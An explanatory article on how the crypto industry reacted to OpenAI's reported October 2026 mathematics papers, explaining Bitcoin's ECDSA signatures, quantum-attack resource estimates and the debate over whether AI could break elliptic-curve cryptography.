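# How crypto markets reacted to OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics results

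## What OpenAI published and how Bitcoin proves ownership

Cryptocurrency prices barely moved in October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers by one of its models. They fell steeply in December, after US security agencies cited advances in AI and urged faster upgrades to encryption. Bitcoin fell nearly 14% on 3 December alone (BNN Bloomberg, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026).

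Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, is a form of money with no bank or issuer behind it. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of its public ledger, the blockchain. The only proof of ownership they accept is a digital signature, which the owner computes with a secret number. The signature's security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In October, people in the crypto industry began to ask whether an AI that could settle hundreds of open problems might also solve this one. Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, warned that the signatures could become insecure within months, according to FintecDaily's *OpenAI数学突破震惊币圈* (2026).

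### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They solve or make progress on 372 open problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had not released the model that wrote them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes it only as an internal frontier model, and says an average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

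OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it succeeded on 372, or roughly one in eleven. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an early survey of the release, OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%.

One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues see no practical consequences for encryption that uses large primes. The theorem removes chance from some methods for checking whether a number is prime, but the methods that rely on chance are already fast.

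Fewer than half of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. These proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify each step of an argument. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language, puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%, while Leech and colleagues counted 42% with a complete certificate. Even when a paper has Lean code, a computer may not have checked the main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, the headline theorem in the Lean file for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, is one of the paper's corollaries.

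OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The withdrawals did little to change the impression the release had made.

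The results OpenAI published included no attack on a cryptographic system. Roberts (2026) noted in *A ‘Mathpocalypse’ is freaking out cyber and finance experts* that the documents describe no way to hack anything and do not bring forward the day when quantum computers crack today's encryption.

The alarm was about what a model with this much mathematical ability might do next. Public-key cryptography, which protects web traffic, bank logins and Bitcoin, rests on problems that cryptographers assume are hard, though nobody has proved it. RSA, a widely used encryption method from 1977, assumes that it is very hard to split a large whole number into its factors. The sceptics do not dispute this. Recht (2026) describes RSA the same way in *Cryptopocalypse*, an essay against what its subtitle calls "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI and encryption. A month before the release, Pimpale (2026)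 had argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break such assumptions.

For decades, the main evidence that these problems are hard was that skilled people had tried to solve them and failed. Skilled people had also failed to solve many of the 372 problems in the release, which the model then settled in a few hours each. A record of human failure is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, which is why the release worried people who had found no flaw in any particular algorithm. Roberts quotes a security expert at Johns Hopkins University: "We might lose public key cryptography." The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported concern among some of the world's leading cryptographers.

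Roberts also conceded that the algorithms may remain secure for years. The problem Bitcoin depends on may have no shortcut for even a stronger mathematician to find, and the October papers give no evidence either way.

### Spending a bitcoin

A bitcoin exists only as an entry in the blockchain. Its owner holds a private key, a secret random number that lets its holder spend the coins. A wallet, which may be an app or a small hardware device, stores private keys. It uses each private key to compute a public key, a number that lets anyone check the owner's signatures without learning the private key. It then uses the public key to compute an address, a shorter string that the owner can give out to receive payments.

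Suppose Ana has one bitcoin and wants to send it to Ben. Her wallet writes a transaction, a short message that identifies the earlier payment in which she received the coin and gives Ben's address as the destination. The wallet combines this message with her private key to produce a signature, then sends the message, the signature and her public key out to the network. Every computer that receives them runs the same checks:

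- that the public key matches the address to which the earlier payment went,
- that the signature fits both the public key and this exact message,
- that Ana has not already spent the coin.

If the transaction is valid, a miner includes it in a block, which is a batch of transactions. Miners are operators who compete to add blocks to the ledger, called the blockchain. A new block is added about every ten minutes.

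Ana never gives a name or password, and her private key never leaves the wallet. Her signature is valid for only one message, so someone who intercepts it cannot redirect the coin or change the amount. But anyone who obtained her private key could make equally valid signatures, and the network's computers could not tell them from hers.

Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a scrambled form of the public key. The public key itself appears on the blockchain only when the owner first spends from the address. Until then, an outsider has no public key from which to work out the private key.

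### The curve behind the signature

Most Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions are signed with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, which both networks run on an elliptic curve called secp256k1. Some newer Bitcoin transactions use Schnorr signatures on the same curve, so a break of the curve would affect them too. The curve's equation is y² = x³ + 7. The coordinates x and y are whole numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. The "curve" is therefore a huge set of scattered points rather than a continuous line.

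A fixed rule for adding points takes any two of them and gives a third. Everyone starts from the same published point, G. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, meaning the sum of d copies of G.

A wallet can compute Q from d quickly even when d is enormous, because it can keep doubling instead of adding G one at a time. It computes 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adds the ones it needs. For example, 13G is 8G + 4G + G. A few hundred such steps are enough for any private key, and a phone can do them in a fraction of a second.

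Finding the private key d from the public key Q is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The points follow no visible order as d increases, so a wrong guess doesn't show whether d is higher or lower. Trying every private key is infeasible because there are nearly 2²⁵⁶ of them, a 78-digit number. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but no existing computer can solve the problem even with those.

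That judgement covers only known methods. Nobody has proved that a much faster one cannot exist, and a proof that the general problem has no fast solution would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in theoretical computer science. A new method that recovered private keys from public keys on ordinary computers would be a mathematical break. The October argument was about how likely such a break is.

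ECDSA bases its signatures on this one-way problem. The wallet condenses the transaction into a number z and picks a fresh random number k. It computes the point kG and takes its x-coordinate, r. It then computes s = (z + rd)/k, again in arithmetic that wraps around, and the pair (r, s) is the signature. To check it, anyone can compute the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q and see whether its x-coordinate equals r. For a genuine signature it does, because Q is dG, so the sum equals ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG. The person checking needs z, Q and the signature, but not d. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without d.

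### SHA-256, and what each failure would mean

SHA-256 is easy to confuse with the first piece of mathematics because Bitcoin depends on both. It is a one-way hash function that takes a message of any length and scrambles it into a 256-bit number called a digest. The same message always gives the same digest, but changing one letter gives an unrelated one. SHA-256 uses no private key.

Bitcoin uses SHA-256 in several places. It supplies the number z in the signature. Together with another hash function, RIPEMD-160, it turns a public key into the most common kinds of address. Each block contains the digest of the block before it, so nobody can alter an old block without rebuilding every later one. Miners keep changing the contents of a block until its digest falls below a target, and the first to succeed adds the block and collects new coins. Ethereum uses the same curve as Bitcoin, but it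 creates addresses with a different hash function, Keccak-256, and no longer has miners.

Anyone who broke secp256k1 could take a public key visible on the blockchain, work out the private key and spend the coins. Blocks would still arrive on schedule, and every signature would be valid. Coins whose public key had not appeared on the blockchain would be safe as long as it stayed hidden.

A failure of SHA-256 would threaten the ledger before it threatened anyone's keys. A miner with a secret shortcut could find blocks faster than others, decide which transactions got through and, with a large enough lead, rewrite recent ones, but still could not sign for other people's coins. A mild shortcut shared by all miners would do little harm, since the Bitcoin software resets the target every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, to keep the pace steady. It would be much worse if someone could construct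 two different messages with the same digest at will. A digest would then no longer reliably identify a block's contents, and because ECDSA signs a transaction's digest, a signature on one message might also be valid for another.

Reports of a threat to "Bitcoin's encryption" blur the difference between signatures and hashing. Neither ECDSA nor SHA-256 encrypts anything, and anyone can read the blockchain. Drake's warning was about the signatures. An unexpected mathematical result does seem more likely to affect elliptic curves than SHA-256. Points on an elliptic curve obey exact algebraic laws, which are the kind of thing mathematicians study and which make it possible to check a signature. The designers of SHA-256 tried to give it as little structure as they could.

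### Why a theft would be final

Banks also rely on public-key cryptography, so a mathematical break would affect them too. Roberts argues that crypto is still the likelier target, because most banks and financial institutions could reverse an AI-powered hacker's transactions, which nobody can do on a blockchain.

A bank controls its own ledger, so when a customer reports a fraud, its staff can confirm the customer's identity by other means, freeze the account that received the money and correct the balance. Bitcoin has no staff who can do this. Once miners have put a transaction in a block and added several more blocks on top, anyone trying to undo it would have to redo the work in all of those blocks faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. Bitcoin's design makes this hard so that strangers can accept payments from one another without a bank.

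There are partial exceptions. The issuers of some tokens, such as digital dollars, can freeze them, and an exchange can block a thief's account if the stolen coins are sent there. In 2016 most of the Ethereum community agreed to change the network's software to return money that an attacker had drained from The DAO, an investment fund on the network. Those who objected kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. Everyone could see which coins that attacker had taken and from where. A payment made by a thief who had recovered a private key would look ordinary and carry a valid signature, and the owner would have to convince other people that it was a theft.

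## How a mathematical break would differ from a quantum attack

In late October 2026 the Ukrainian finance site Minfin published *Чи зможе ШІ зламати біткоїн раніше за квантовий комп’ютер* ("Can AI break Bitcoin before a quantum computer?"). The article covers why OpenAI's papers frightened the crypto community, how the AI scenario differs from a quantum attack, and what would happen to people's money if familiar cryptography were broken. According to its summary, the fear arose because AI's record mathematical discoveries have led experts to talk about a breakthrough that could get around the usual protection of digital assets long before quantum computers are fully working.

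Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a quantum computer would recover a private key, and the open question is when somebody can build one that is large and reliable enough. With a mathematical break, nobody knows whether a method exists.

### What a quantum attack would take

Each bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer's qubits can hold a combination of both, and a few hundred qubits can hold a combination of more numbers than anyone could list. Reading them out gives only one of those numbers, so a quantum computer can't find a private key just by trying every key at once. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to make the useless outcomes cancel, as waves can, so that the reading probably gives a number that an ordinary computer can use to work out the private key. Shor's algorithm solves both the elliptic-curve problem behind Bitcoin's signatures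 and the factoring problem behind RSA.

The main obstacle to a quantum attack is noise. Physical qubits are so error-prone that engineers have to combine many of them, hundreds in Google's design, into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the resources an attack would need therefore usually give a number of physical qubits and a running time.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in March, estimates that recovering a private key would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. It assumes a scaled-up version of chips that Google has already demonstrated, with about one error per thousand operations. One version of the design would take 18 minutes to recover a key, and the other, which needs fewer qubits, would take 23. Half of the calculation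 doesn't involve the victim's public key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the public key.

An attack that takes nine minutes could be fast enough to steal a payment before it is confirmed. When Ana pays Ben, her transaction waits in public view, with her public key, until a miner puts it in a block. A thief who recovered her private key during the wait could sign a rival payment and offer miners a higher fee. Babbush and colleagues call this an on-spend attack. Blocks are ten minutes apart on average, but the wait varies, and they give a nine-minute attack slightly less than a 41% chance of success under idealised conditions. An at-rest attack, which targets coins whose public key has long been visible, could take days and still work.

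The French company Alice & Bob published a much lower estimate of the qubits needed in October. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimated that 29,588 of the company's "cat qubits" could recover a secp256k1 private key in 61.8 minutes. Qubits suffer from two kinds of error: bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which disturb the combination of the two. A cat qubit stores its information in a microwave field, and adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. The design therefore corrects only phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits.

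That only works if bit flips almost never happen anywhere on the chip during the hour-long run. Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that the bit-flip time, roughly how long an idle qubit keeps its 0 or 1, would have to be about 17 years. That is more than 20 million times longer than the best times measured while keeping quantum control, which are 15 to 22 seconds in single qubits. Nobody has yet shown that the protection against bit flips survives the operations of a real computation, or works on a chip with many cat qubits. InternetUA's *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (2026) mistakenly gave the required time as about 100 years, which is the figure for breaking RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a much longer calculation.

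The qubit count may be too high. Pappalardo and colleagues worked out only the RSA attack in full and reused its parts for Bitcoin's curve, so they call their figures for the curve rough upper bounds.

Some designs need even fewer qubits but are far slower. In September, IonQ, an American company that builds trapped-ion quantum computers, estimated that 19,397 physical qubits would be enough, with each attempt taking about 25.7 days (*IonQ Compiles Shor’s Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions*, 2026). An attacker with a machine that slow could steal only coins whose public keys had been visible for weeks.

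### What quantum computers can do now

Public demonstrations of quantum attacks have so far broken only very small keys. In April 2026 Project Eleven, a company that works on protecting digital assets from quantum computers, awarded one bitcoin for the largest public quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography up to then. The winner, Lelli, recovered a 15-bit private key, which meant finding one number among 32,767. A phone could try them all in well under a second. The first public demonstration, in September 2025, had broken a 6-bit key. Progress was quick, but Bitcoin's private keys have 256 bits.

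In June an advisory board to the crypto exchange Coinbase stressed that no quantum computer could break blockchain cryptography, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). InternetUA's late-October report on the Alice & Bob estimate also said that no machine with the required characteristics existed.

### How AI is speeding up the quantum route

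AI is also reducing the resources a quantum attack would need, though Minfin's headline contrasts AI with quantum computers. Google had kept its circuit, the exact sequence of quantum operations, secret. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders confirm that a circuit of the stated size exists without seeing it, and software that could check other people's circuits and calculate the resources they need. On 30 May the crypto company Eigen Labs used that software to launch a public contest called ECDSA.Fail.

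More than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to reduce the resources needed to add two points on secp256k1, a step that a quantum attack has to repeat many times. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of the most resource-intensive operations, so lower was better. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reported that entrants had lowered the score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion by 26 July, a cut of 86%.

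The 86% overstates the advance, because the contest started from a circuit much worse than Google's. Google's circuit scored about 2.99 billion, so the winning entry halved the best earlier figure. That comparison is also inexact, because the contest used an easier version of the step than a full attack needs. Long and colleagues also built a version that fits the full attack, and it scored about 1.96 billion after adjusting for occasional errors, roughly a third below Google's.

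Nobody carried out an attack in the contest, and its circuits leave out the overhead of correcting errors in physical qubits. Long and colleagues write that the agents complemented human judgment. The task also suited AI unusually well, because a program could check and score every attempt. The results are good evidence that AI can refine a known attack, but much weaker evidence that it could invent a new one.

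Eli Ben-Sasson, the chief executive of StarkWare, whose researchers took part, told The Block that "every timeline anyone has quoted you for Q-Day needs to be cut too", referring to the day a quantum computer can recover private keys from public keys. He is right that the timelines should shorten, but nobody can convert the score into years. The winning circuit uses 1,151 logical qubits, and the smaller of Google's two designs needs at most 1,200, so most of the gain would come from a shorter run on a machine of about the same size. A later entry designed to minimize qubits uses 813, which would matter more, but the machine still has to be built.

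### Hardware, and what a thief could do with it

A thief with a quantum computer would need one of the most complicated machines ever built and would have to run it again for every key. Google's design, running continuously, could recover 60 to 80 keys a day. Alice & Bob's could recover about 23 a day, and IonQ's could make about 14 attempts a year. Thieves would target the largest balances first, so most small holders would have some time to react.

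A mathematical break would run on ordinary computers, but it could need very little computing or a great deal. If a data centre needed several weeks to break each key, the effect would be much like that of a slow quantum computer. If a laptop could do it in one second, anyone with a copy of the program could empty thousands of addresses in a day. On-spend attacks would then also work on Ethereum, which settles transactions in about 12 seconds, too quickly for a nine-minute quantum attack.

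Finding the method might also cost little, as OpenAI's October results did on average. Breaking secp256k1 could be far harder than the average problem on OpenAI's list, or impossible, but the leading AI companies already have the equipment to try.

The owner's loss would be equally final in both cases. In an on-spend attack, the owner could try to outbid the thief by offering miners a higher fee, but the thief could fund bids from the stolen coins. Babbush and colleagues describe a "scorched earth" outcome in which the owner stops the theft only by offering the miners nearly the whole value of the coins. The network itself would keep running after a quantum theft, as it would after a break of the curve; Babbush and colleagues consider quantum attacks on Bitcoin mining infeasible.

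### Warning signs and secrecy

Babbush and colleagues advise against relying on gradual warning of a quantum attack, which many people expect to come as bigger chips and then public attacks on 20-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit keys. They think progress comes in jumps, when a team clears a particular engineering obstacle such as getting error rates low enough for error correction to work. A team that cleared every obstacle before trying a 32-bit key might break a 256-bit key soon afterwards. The researchers argue that it may be too late to start replacing the signatures by the time anyone demonstrates a 32-bit attack in public.

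They also expect laboratories to publish less as they get closer, and think the first such machines could conceivably be "detected on the blockchain rather than announced". Google's decision to withhold its circuit is an early example. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) defended the decision as a way to warn people without giving criminals a plan, and urged other research teams to do the same.

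Still, outsiders can follow much of the progress in quantum computing. Babbush and colleagues name 18 companies building quantum computers. These companies describe their progress to compete for investors and customers. A secret government programme would be harder to follow, but it too would need specialised equipment, scarce experts and years of work.

A mathematical break might give no sign at all. The method could be a few pages long, and an AI company could find it with a model that outsiders have never used, like the one behind OpenAI's October papers. The people who found a break could warn the networks quietly, publish it or steal. On a podcast in October, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya described a scenario in which someone uses AI to empty the wallet of Satoshi, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, bets on a fall in the price and then tells everyone (Stone, 2026, *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's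 Locks?*). That thief needs the theft to become public because the bet makes money only if the price falls. A more patient thief could take coins from unrelated addresses, and each victim would probably assume that someone had stolen a password or a device.

A mathematical method might be harder to keep exclusive than to hide. If one model found it after a few hours of work, a rival company's model might find it too, especially once people had heard rumours about where to look. A quantum thief's rivals would have to build their own quantum computer. Withholding the details would also give less protection after a mathematical break, because the method would be usable as soon as it leaked. Google can fairly safely publish an estimate of the computing resources a quantum attack would need, because nobody owns a computer that could run it.

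### Which defences help

Keeping a public key off the blockchain helps against both threats until the owner spends. A user who paid a high enough fee would probably get the transaction into a block within the hour the Alice & Bob machine needs. The odds are much worse against Google's faster design, and a mathematical method that took seconds would leave almost no protection during a payment.

Longer keys are a poor defence against a quantum attack. Babbush and colleagues found that the number of logical qubits their attack needs grows in proportion to the length of the key, so breaking a key twice as long would take a machine about twice as large. The protection that longer keys would give against a mathematical break depends on the method used.

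The lasting remedy for the quantum threat is to replace the signatures with post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. Most of these schemes don't rely on elliptic curves, so they would also protect against a break limited to the curve. But AI might find weaknesses in the replacements. It had already weakened one candidate, HAWK, by July, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's quantum plan assumes some algorithms break* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted that month by Willison (2026), thought this was a very good time for AI to get better at finding such flaws because the world was already changing its algorithms, "unless AIs succeed in undermining all of our hard problems altogether". Hash-based signatures, whose security rests only on a hash function, would remain secure even if AI undermined many of those problems.

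The bigger difference is how much time the networks would have to prepare. Google has set a 2029 deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography, and Ethereum's developers are aiming for December 2029. Those dates make sense if the danger arrives in the 2030s. A mathematical break in 2027 would come before the new signatures were ready, and upgrading later would not protect coins already stolen.

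### Can anyone predict either one?

The cryptographer Ethan Heilman, who co-wrote a draft change to Bitcoin (BIP-360) meant to reduce its exposure to quantum computers, argues that the AI risk is harder to predict than the quantum risk. People have at least put dates on the quantum risk. In November 2025 Théau Peronnin, chief executive of Alice & Bob, expected machines that could crack Bitcoin a few years after 2030 (Edwards, 2025, *Quantum computers could be powerful enough to crack Bitcoin*). In March 2026 Justin Drake, the Ethereum researcher who later raised the alarm about AI, put the chance that a quantum computer would recover a Bitcoin private key by 2032 at 10% or more (Protos, *Bitcoin's quantum deadline just moved up*). In May Project Eleven chose 2033 as its baseline. Long and colleagues cite another analysis that gives a range of 2027 to 2033.

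These forecasts are less steady than they look, because the estimates behind them keep changing. The number of physical qubits that experts thought necessary to break RSA with 2,048-bit keys fell from tens of millions to a million and then, by February 2026, to 100,000, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Part of that fall reflects bolder assumptions about hardware that nobody has built. One design that uses neutral atoms needs as few as 10,000 physical qubits to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. Some of the unpredictability that Heilman sees in AI also affects the quantum forecasts. If contestants with AI agents can halve the resources needed for a central step in two months, a forecast that assumes a steady pace of human research will probably give too late a date.

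Heilman's argument still holds. Forecasters can track progress toward a quantum attack by the number of qubits, their error rates and how long they keep their state. The present gap between these figures and the published requirements makes a quantum theft in the next few months very unlikely. Forecasters can't measure progress toward a mathematical break in the same way, because the method it requires may not exist. The success rate of OpenAI's model in October is no guide to this problem.

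A mathematical break is harder to predict than a quantum attack, but that doesn't make it more likely or sooner. Most forecasters expect a large enough quantum computer to be built eventually, while a fast method for ordinary computers may never be found. Minfin's "much earlier" is possible, but nobody has given a well-founded probability for it. Drake's October warning had the same limit, because Drake mentioned months as a worst case and gave no measurement that others could use to check whether the danger was getting closer.

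## The October argument over whether Bitcoin's signatures could fail within months

Drake posted the warning on X on 7 October, the day after OpenAI released the papers. He is a senior researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. The post drew millions of views, and by the next day cryptographers, wallet makers and investors were arguing about it in public. Some were responding to a stronger claim than Drake had made.

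### What Drake claimed

Drake wrote that it was now "reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before qday", and that in the worst case this could happen "in months not years". He defined a break as recovering a private key quickly, for example in one week, on available hardware such as a large cluster of GPUs, the processors that run most AI models (quoted in Torpey, 2026, *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*).

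That definition is demanding because the best published methods for ordinary computers need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, a 39-digit number, to recover a secp256k1 private key. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each doing ten billion steps a second (a generous guess), would complete about 6 × 10²⁰ steps in a week. To finish in that time, a new method would have to cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 500 million billion. Making the search a million times faster would be a major mathematical discovery, but it would still leave every private key out of reach.

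A thief whose method barely met Drake's definition could recover one private key a week. That is too slow to intercept a payment, so the thief would probably target large balances whose public keys are already on the blockchain.

Drake attached no probability to the warning, and its two deadlines may be years apart. After Google's March paper, he put the chance of a quantum computer cracking live cryptography by 2032 at 50%, according to Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032*. If Q-day comes around then, an AI break in 2030 would still fit the first half of his sentence. He gave months only as the worst case. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) reported that he now considered 2027 to 2028 the period of risk. A day later, he again said weaknesses could appear within months, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum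 Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026).

Drake reported no vulnerability, and nobody had demonstrated a practical attack of the kind he described, as the Korean journalist 채 (2026) notes in *비트코인·이더리움 서명, 양자컴퓨터보다 AI가 먼저 뚫을 수도…드레이크 ‘벙커 모드’ 촉구*. As a precaution, Drake proposed moving funds to fresh addresses whose public keys have never been revealed, which he called bunker mode, and he told people not to hurry.

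Some coverage left out these qualifications. *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026) described the post as a prediction that AI will break elliptic-curve cryptography within months, and said Drake saw the breakthrough as essentially inevitable. Drake's sentence described a possibility and a worst case, which supports neither reading. Wise's point that the advice was old is better supported. In 2008, Satoshi had recommended a new key pair for every transaction, and BitGo, which stores digital assets for clients, replied to Drake that it had been offering bunker mode since 2013.

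Wise also notes that Drake had spent months warning about quantum computers and co-wrote Google's March paper. Drake therefore knows the subject well, and he also has a reputation for early warnings to protect. Ethereum, his employer's network, was already planning to replace its signatures, and that plan would look wiser if the danger came sooner. But Ethereum uses the same curve as Bitcoin, so he was not simply criticizing a competitor.

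### Why Drake thought AI might get there first

Drake's most specific evidence was a set of beliefs that had recently turned out to be false. 채 reports that Drake called the previous few days humbling for human mathematical intuition and gave two examples. One was the expectation that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n × log n steps. The other was the 3SUM conjecture, which holds that any method needs at least about n² steps to find out whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. Drake also pointed to what he called a warning shot in May, the unexpected disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

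These examples make a better case than the number of results OpenAI published, because in each one experts had been confident of something untrue, which is worse than having failed to prove something true. The first two beliefs were also about how fast a computer can do a task, as is the belief that secp256k1 is secure.

A method that took n^1.99 steps instead of n² would be enough to refute the 3SUM conjecture. For a list of a billion numbers, it would save only about a fifth of the work, and Bitcoin's signatures could survive many improvements of that size. Refuting such a conjecture shows that experts can misjudge where a limit lies, but it may be very weak evidence of how much faster methods can get.

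Drake's second argument was that elliptic curves, unlike hash functions, have a rich structure that mathematicians can study with sophisticated tools. Mathematicians have used the structure of certain unusual curves to break them, and designers of cryptographic systems now avoid those curves. The known shortcuts do not work on secp256k1, but Drake worries that a better mathematician might find one that does. The earlier breaks make his worry reasonable, but they do not show that such a shortcut exists.

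The rest of the post was more speculative. Drake said OpenAI's results made it clear that mathematical superintelligence had arrived. According to FintecDaily, he expected centuries of mathematical progress within a few weeks, and asked whether 64-byte ECDSA signatures had always been too good to be true, secure only because nobody had yet found a way to break them. Cryptographers would accept that last point, since nobody has proved that ECDSA is secure. But it was already true before October, and it gives no reason to expect a break within months.

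### The sceptics

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the crypto exchange Coinbase, gave the bluntest reply, saying there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics behind elliptic curves had weakened. Torpey reports that he called the idea of a break within months "the very definition of FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), the crypto industry's usual term for scare stories. According to Stone's summary, Lindell also argued that an AI that proves hard theorems has not shown that it can solve the specific problem on which ECDSA rests.

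Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at Trezor, similarly said that no credible research had undermined the mathematics of ECDSA. The Block published his comment on 8 October in a report on the industry's split over Drake's warning.

Lindell and Bourdon both work for companies that a panic could hurt. Coinbase depends on customers who trust it with their coins. Trezor makes hardware wallets, small devices that keep a private key away from hackers but would be little help against a thief who could calculate that key from the public key. Meltem Demirors, a general partner at the investment firm Crucible, thanked Drake for a measured announcement and asked what it implied for hardware wallets and for multi-signature storage, in which several private keys have to approve a payment. Lindell and Bourdon could still be right despite their commercial interests. A published attack would refute them, but nobody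 produced one in October.

Their statements also do not contradict Drake's, because he never claimed that the mathematics had weakened. The two sides disagree about how reassuring the lack of evidence for a weakness is.

There is good reason to doubt that Bitcoin's signatures can be broken easily. Cryptographers have worked on elliptic curves since the 1980s, and since Bitcoin became valuable, anyone who broke secp256k1, the curve its signatures use, could have made a fortune. If an easy method existed, somebody would probably have found it. But this argument is weaker for methods that those people were unable to find, and OpenAI's model had just solved problems that were beyond such people.

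The lack of warning signs is less comforting, because a mathematical break might come suddenly, as Blockworks' *Can blockchains save the internet?* also points out. Lindell could speak in October only for the evidence he had seen, and published research is only part of what people know. In December the public learned that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made unpublished advances bearing on encryption, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, stresses that, as far as outsiders can tell, "cracked" is the wrong word for them.

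Haseeb Qureshi of Dragonfly, a firm that invests in crypto projects, took a position between Drake and Lindell. His post, "Against Cryptographic Doomerism", put the chance that "everything is totally fine" at 95%, but he still wanted blockchains to prepare. According to Roberts, he argued that they must improve how they make decisions and, for now, put speed ahead of decentralised purity, the principle that nobody should be able to push a change through quickly. He also objected that moving coins protects them only until they are moved again, and proposed a backup signature that networks could add in advance. His advice fits his interests as an investor in the industry, since he gains if holders stay calm and if the networks survive a break.

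### Those who shared the worry

Stone relays a report in The Block that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, shared Drake's concerns. Green is probably also the unnamed Johns Hopkins expert whom Roberts quotes as fearing the loss of public-key cryptography. His concern carries particular weight because he had sounded much calmer in July, when he hoped, in a passage Willison quotes, that attacks by AI would leave cryptographers with real confidence in the problems that survived.

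Even then he made an exception for a world he called "Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described several worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are truly hard. In Minicrypt one-way functions exist, so hashing works, but public-key encryption is impossible. Two strangers could no longer agree on a secret over an open line, as a browser and a bank do at the start of every visit. But Bitcoin needs only digital signatures, not encryption, and cryptographers can build signatures from one-way functions alone. If Green's fear came true in this form, Bitcoin would face a dangerous changeover but could end up with working signatures.

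Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied to Drake the same day. He advised against a scramble to move funds but wrote that people should "take the risks to cryptography from AI-accelerated math seriously". He gave no date for a break of elliptic curves. Most people had assumed that elliptic curves would fall while hashes and lattices stayed safe, he wrote, but he saw a considerable chance that two years of AI mathematics would seriously reduce the security in practice of lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum schemes. Like Drake, Buterin has a stake in Ethereum and its plans, but his comments cast doubt on some of the replacements that any network, including Ethereum, might choose.

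The Information also found concern among leading cryptographers outside the crypto industry, so the worry was not limited to people with coins or a network to protect. No one who raised it in October offered a way to measure the danger.

The boldest forecasts came from the podcast *Moonshots*, whose co-host Alexander Wissner-Gross said on 15 October that "crypto depends on math being hard", and that AI solving mathematics would disrupt the industry before quantum computers did. He added that networks take years to agree on new signatures, and that the delay favours attackers. Another co-host replied that AI can find stronger cryptography too, so the result would be an arms race. Both points are sound, but stronger signatures would protect coins only once a network had adopted them, and Wissner-Gross was talking about the years before that.

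A week later, on the 21 October episode, Wissner-Gross went further. He took a post on elliptic curves that Anthropic had published on 16 October as a sign that the leading models can "probably achieve astonishing inversion attacks against crypto systems". An inversion attack would run a one-way calculation backwards, for example to get a private key from a public key. The post does not support his claim. Anthropic described how its model Claude had traced the origin of some US government curves, which Bitcoin doesn't use, and stated that this was not a break or a new attack and that readers didn't need to do anything.

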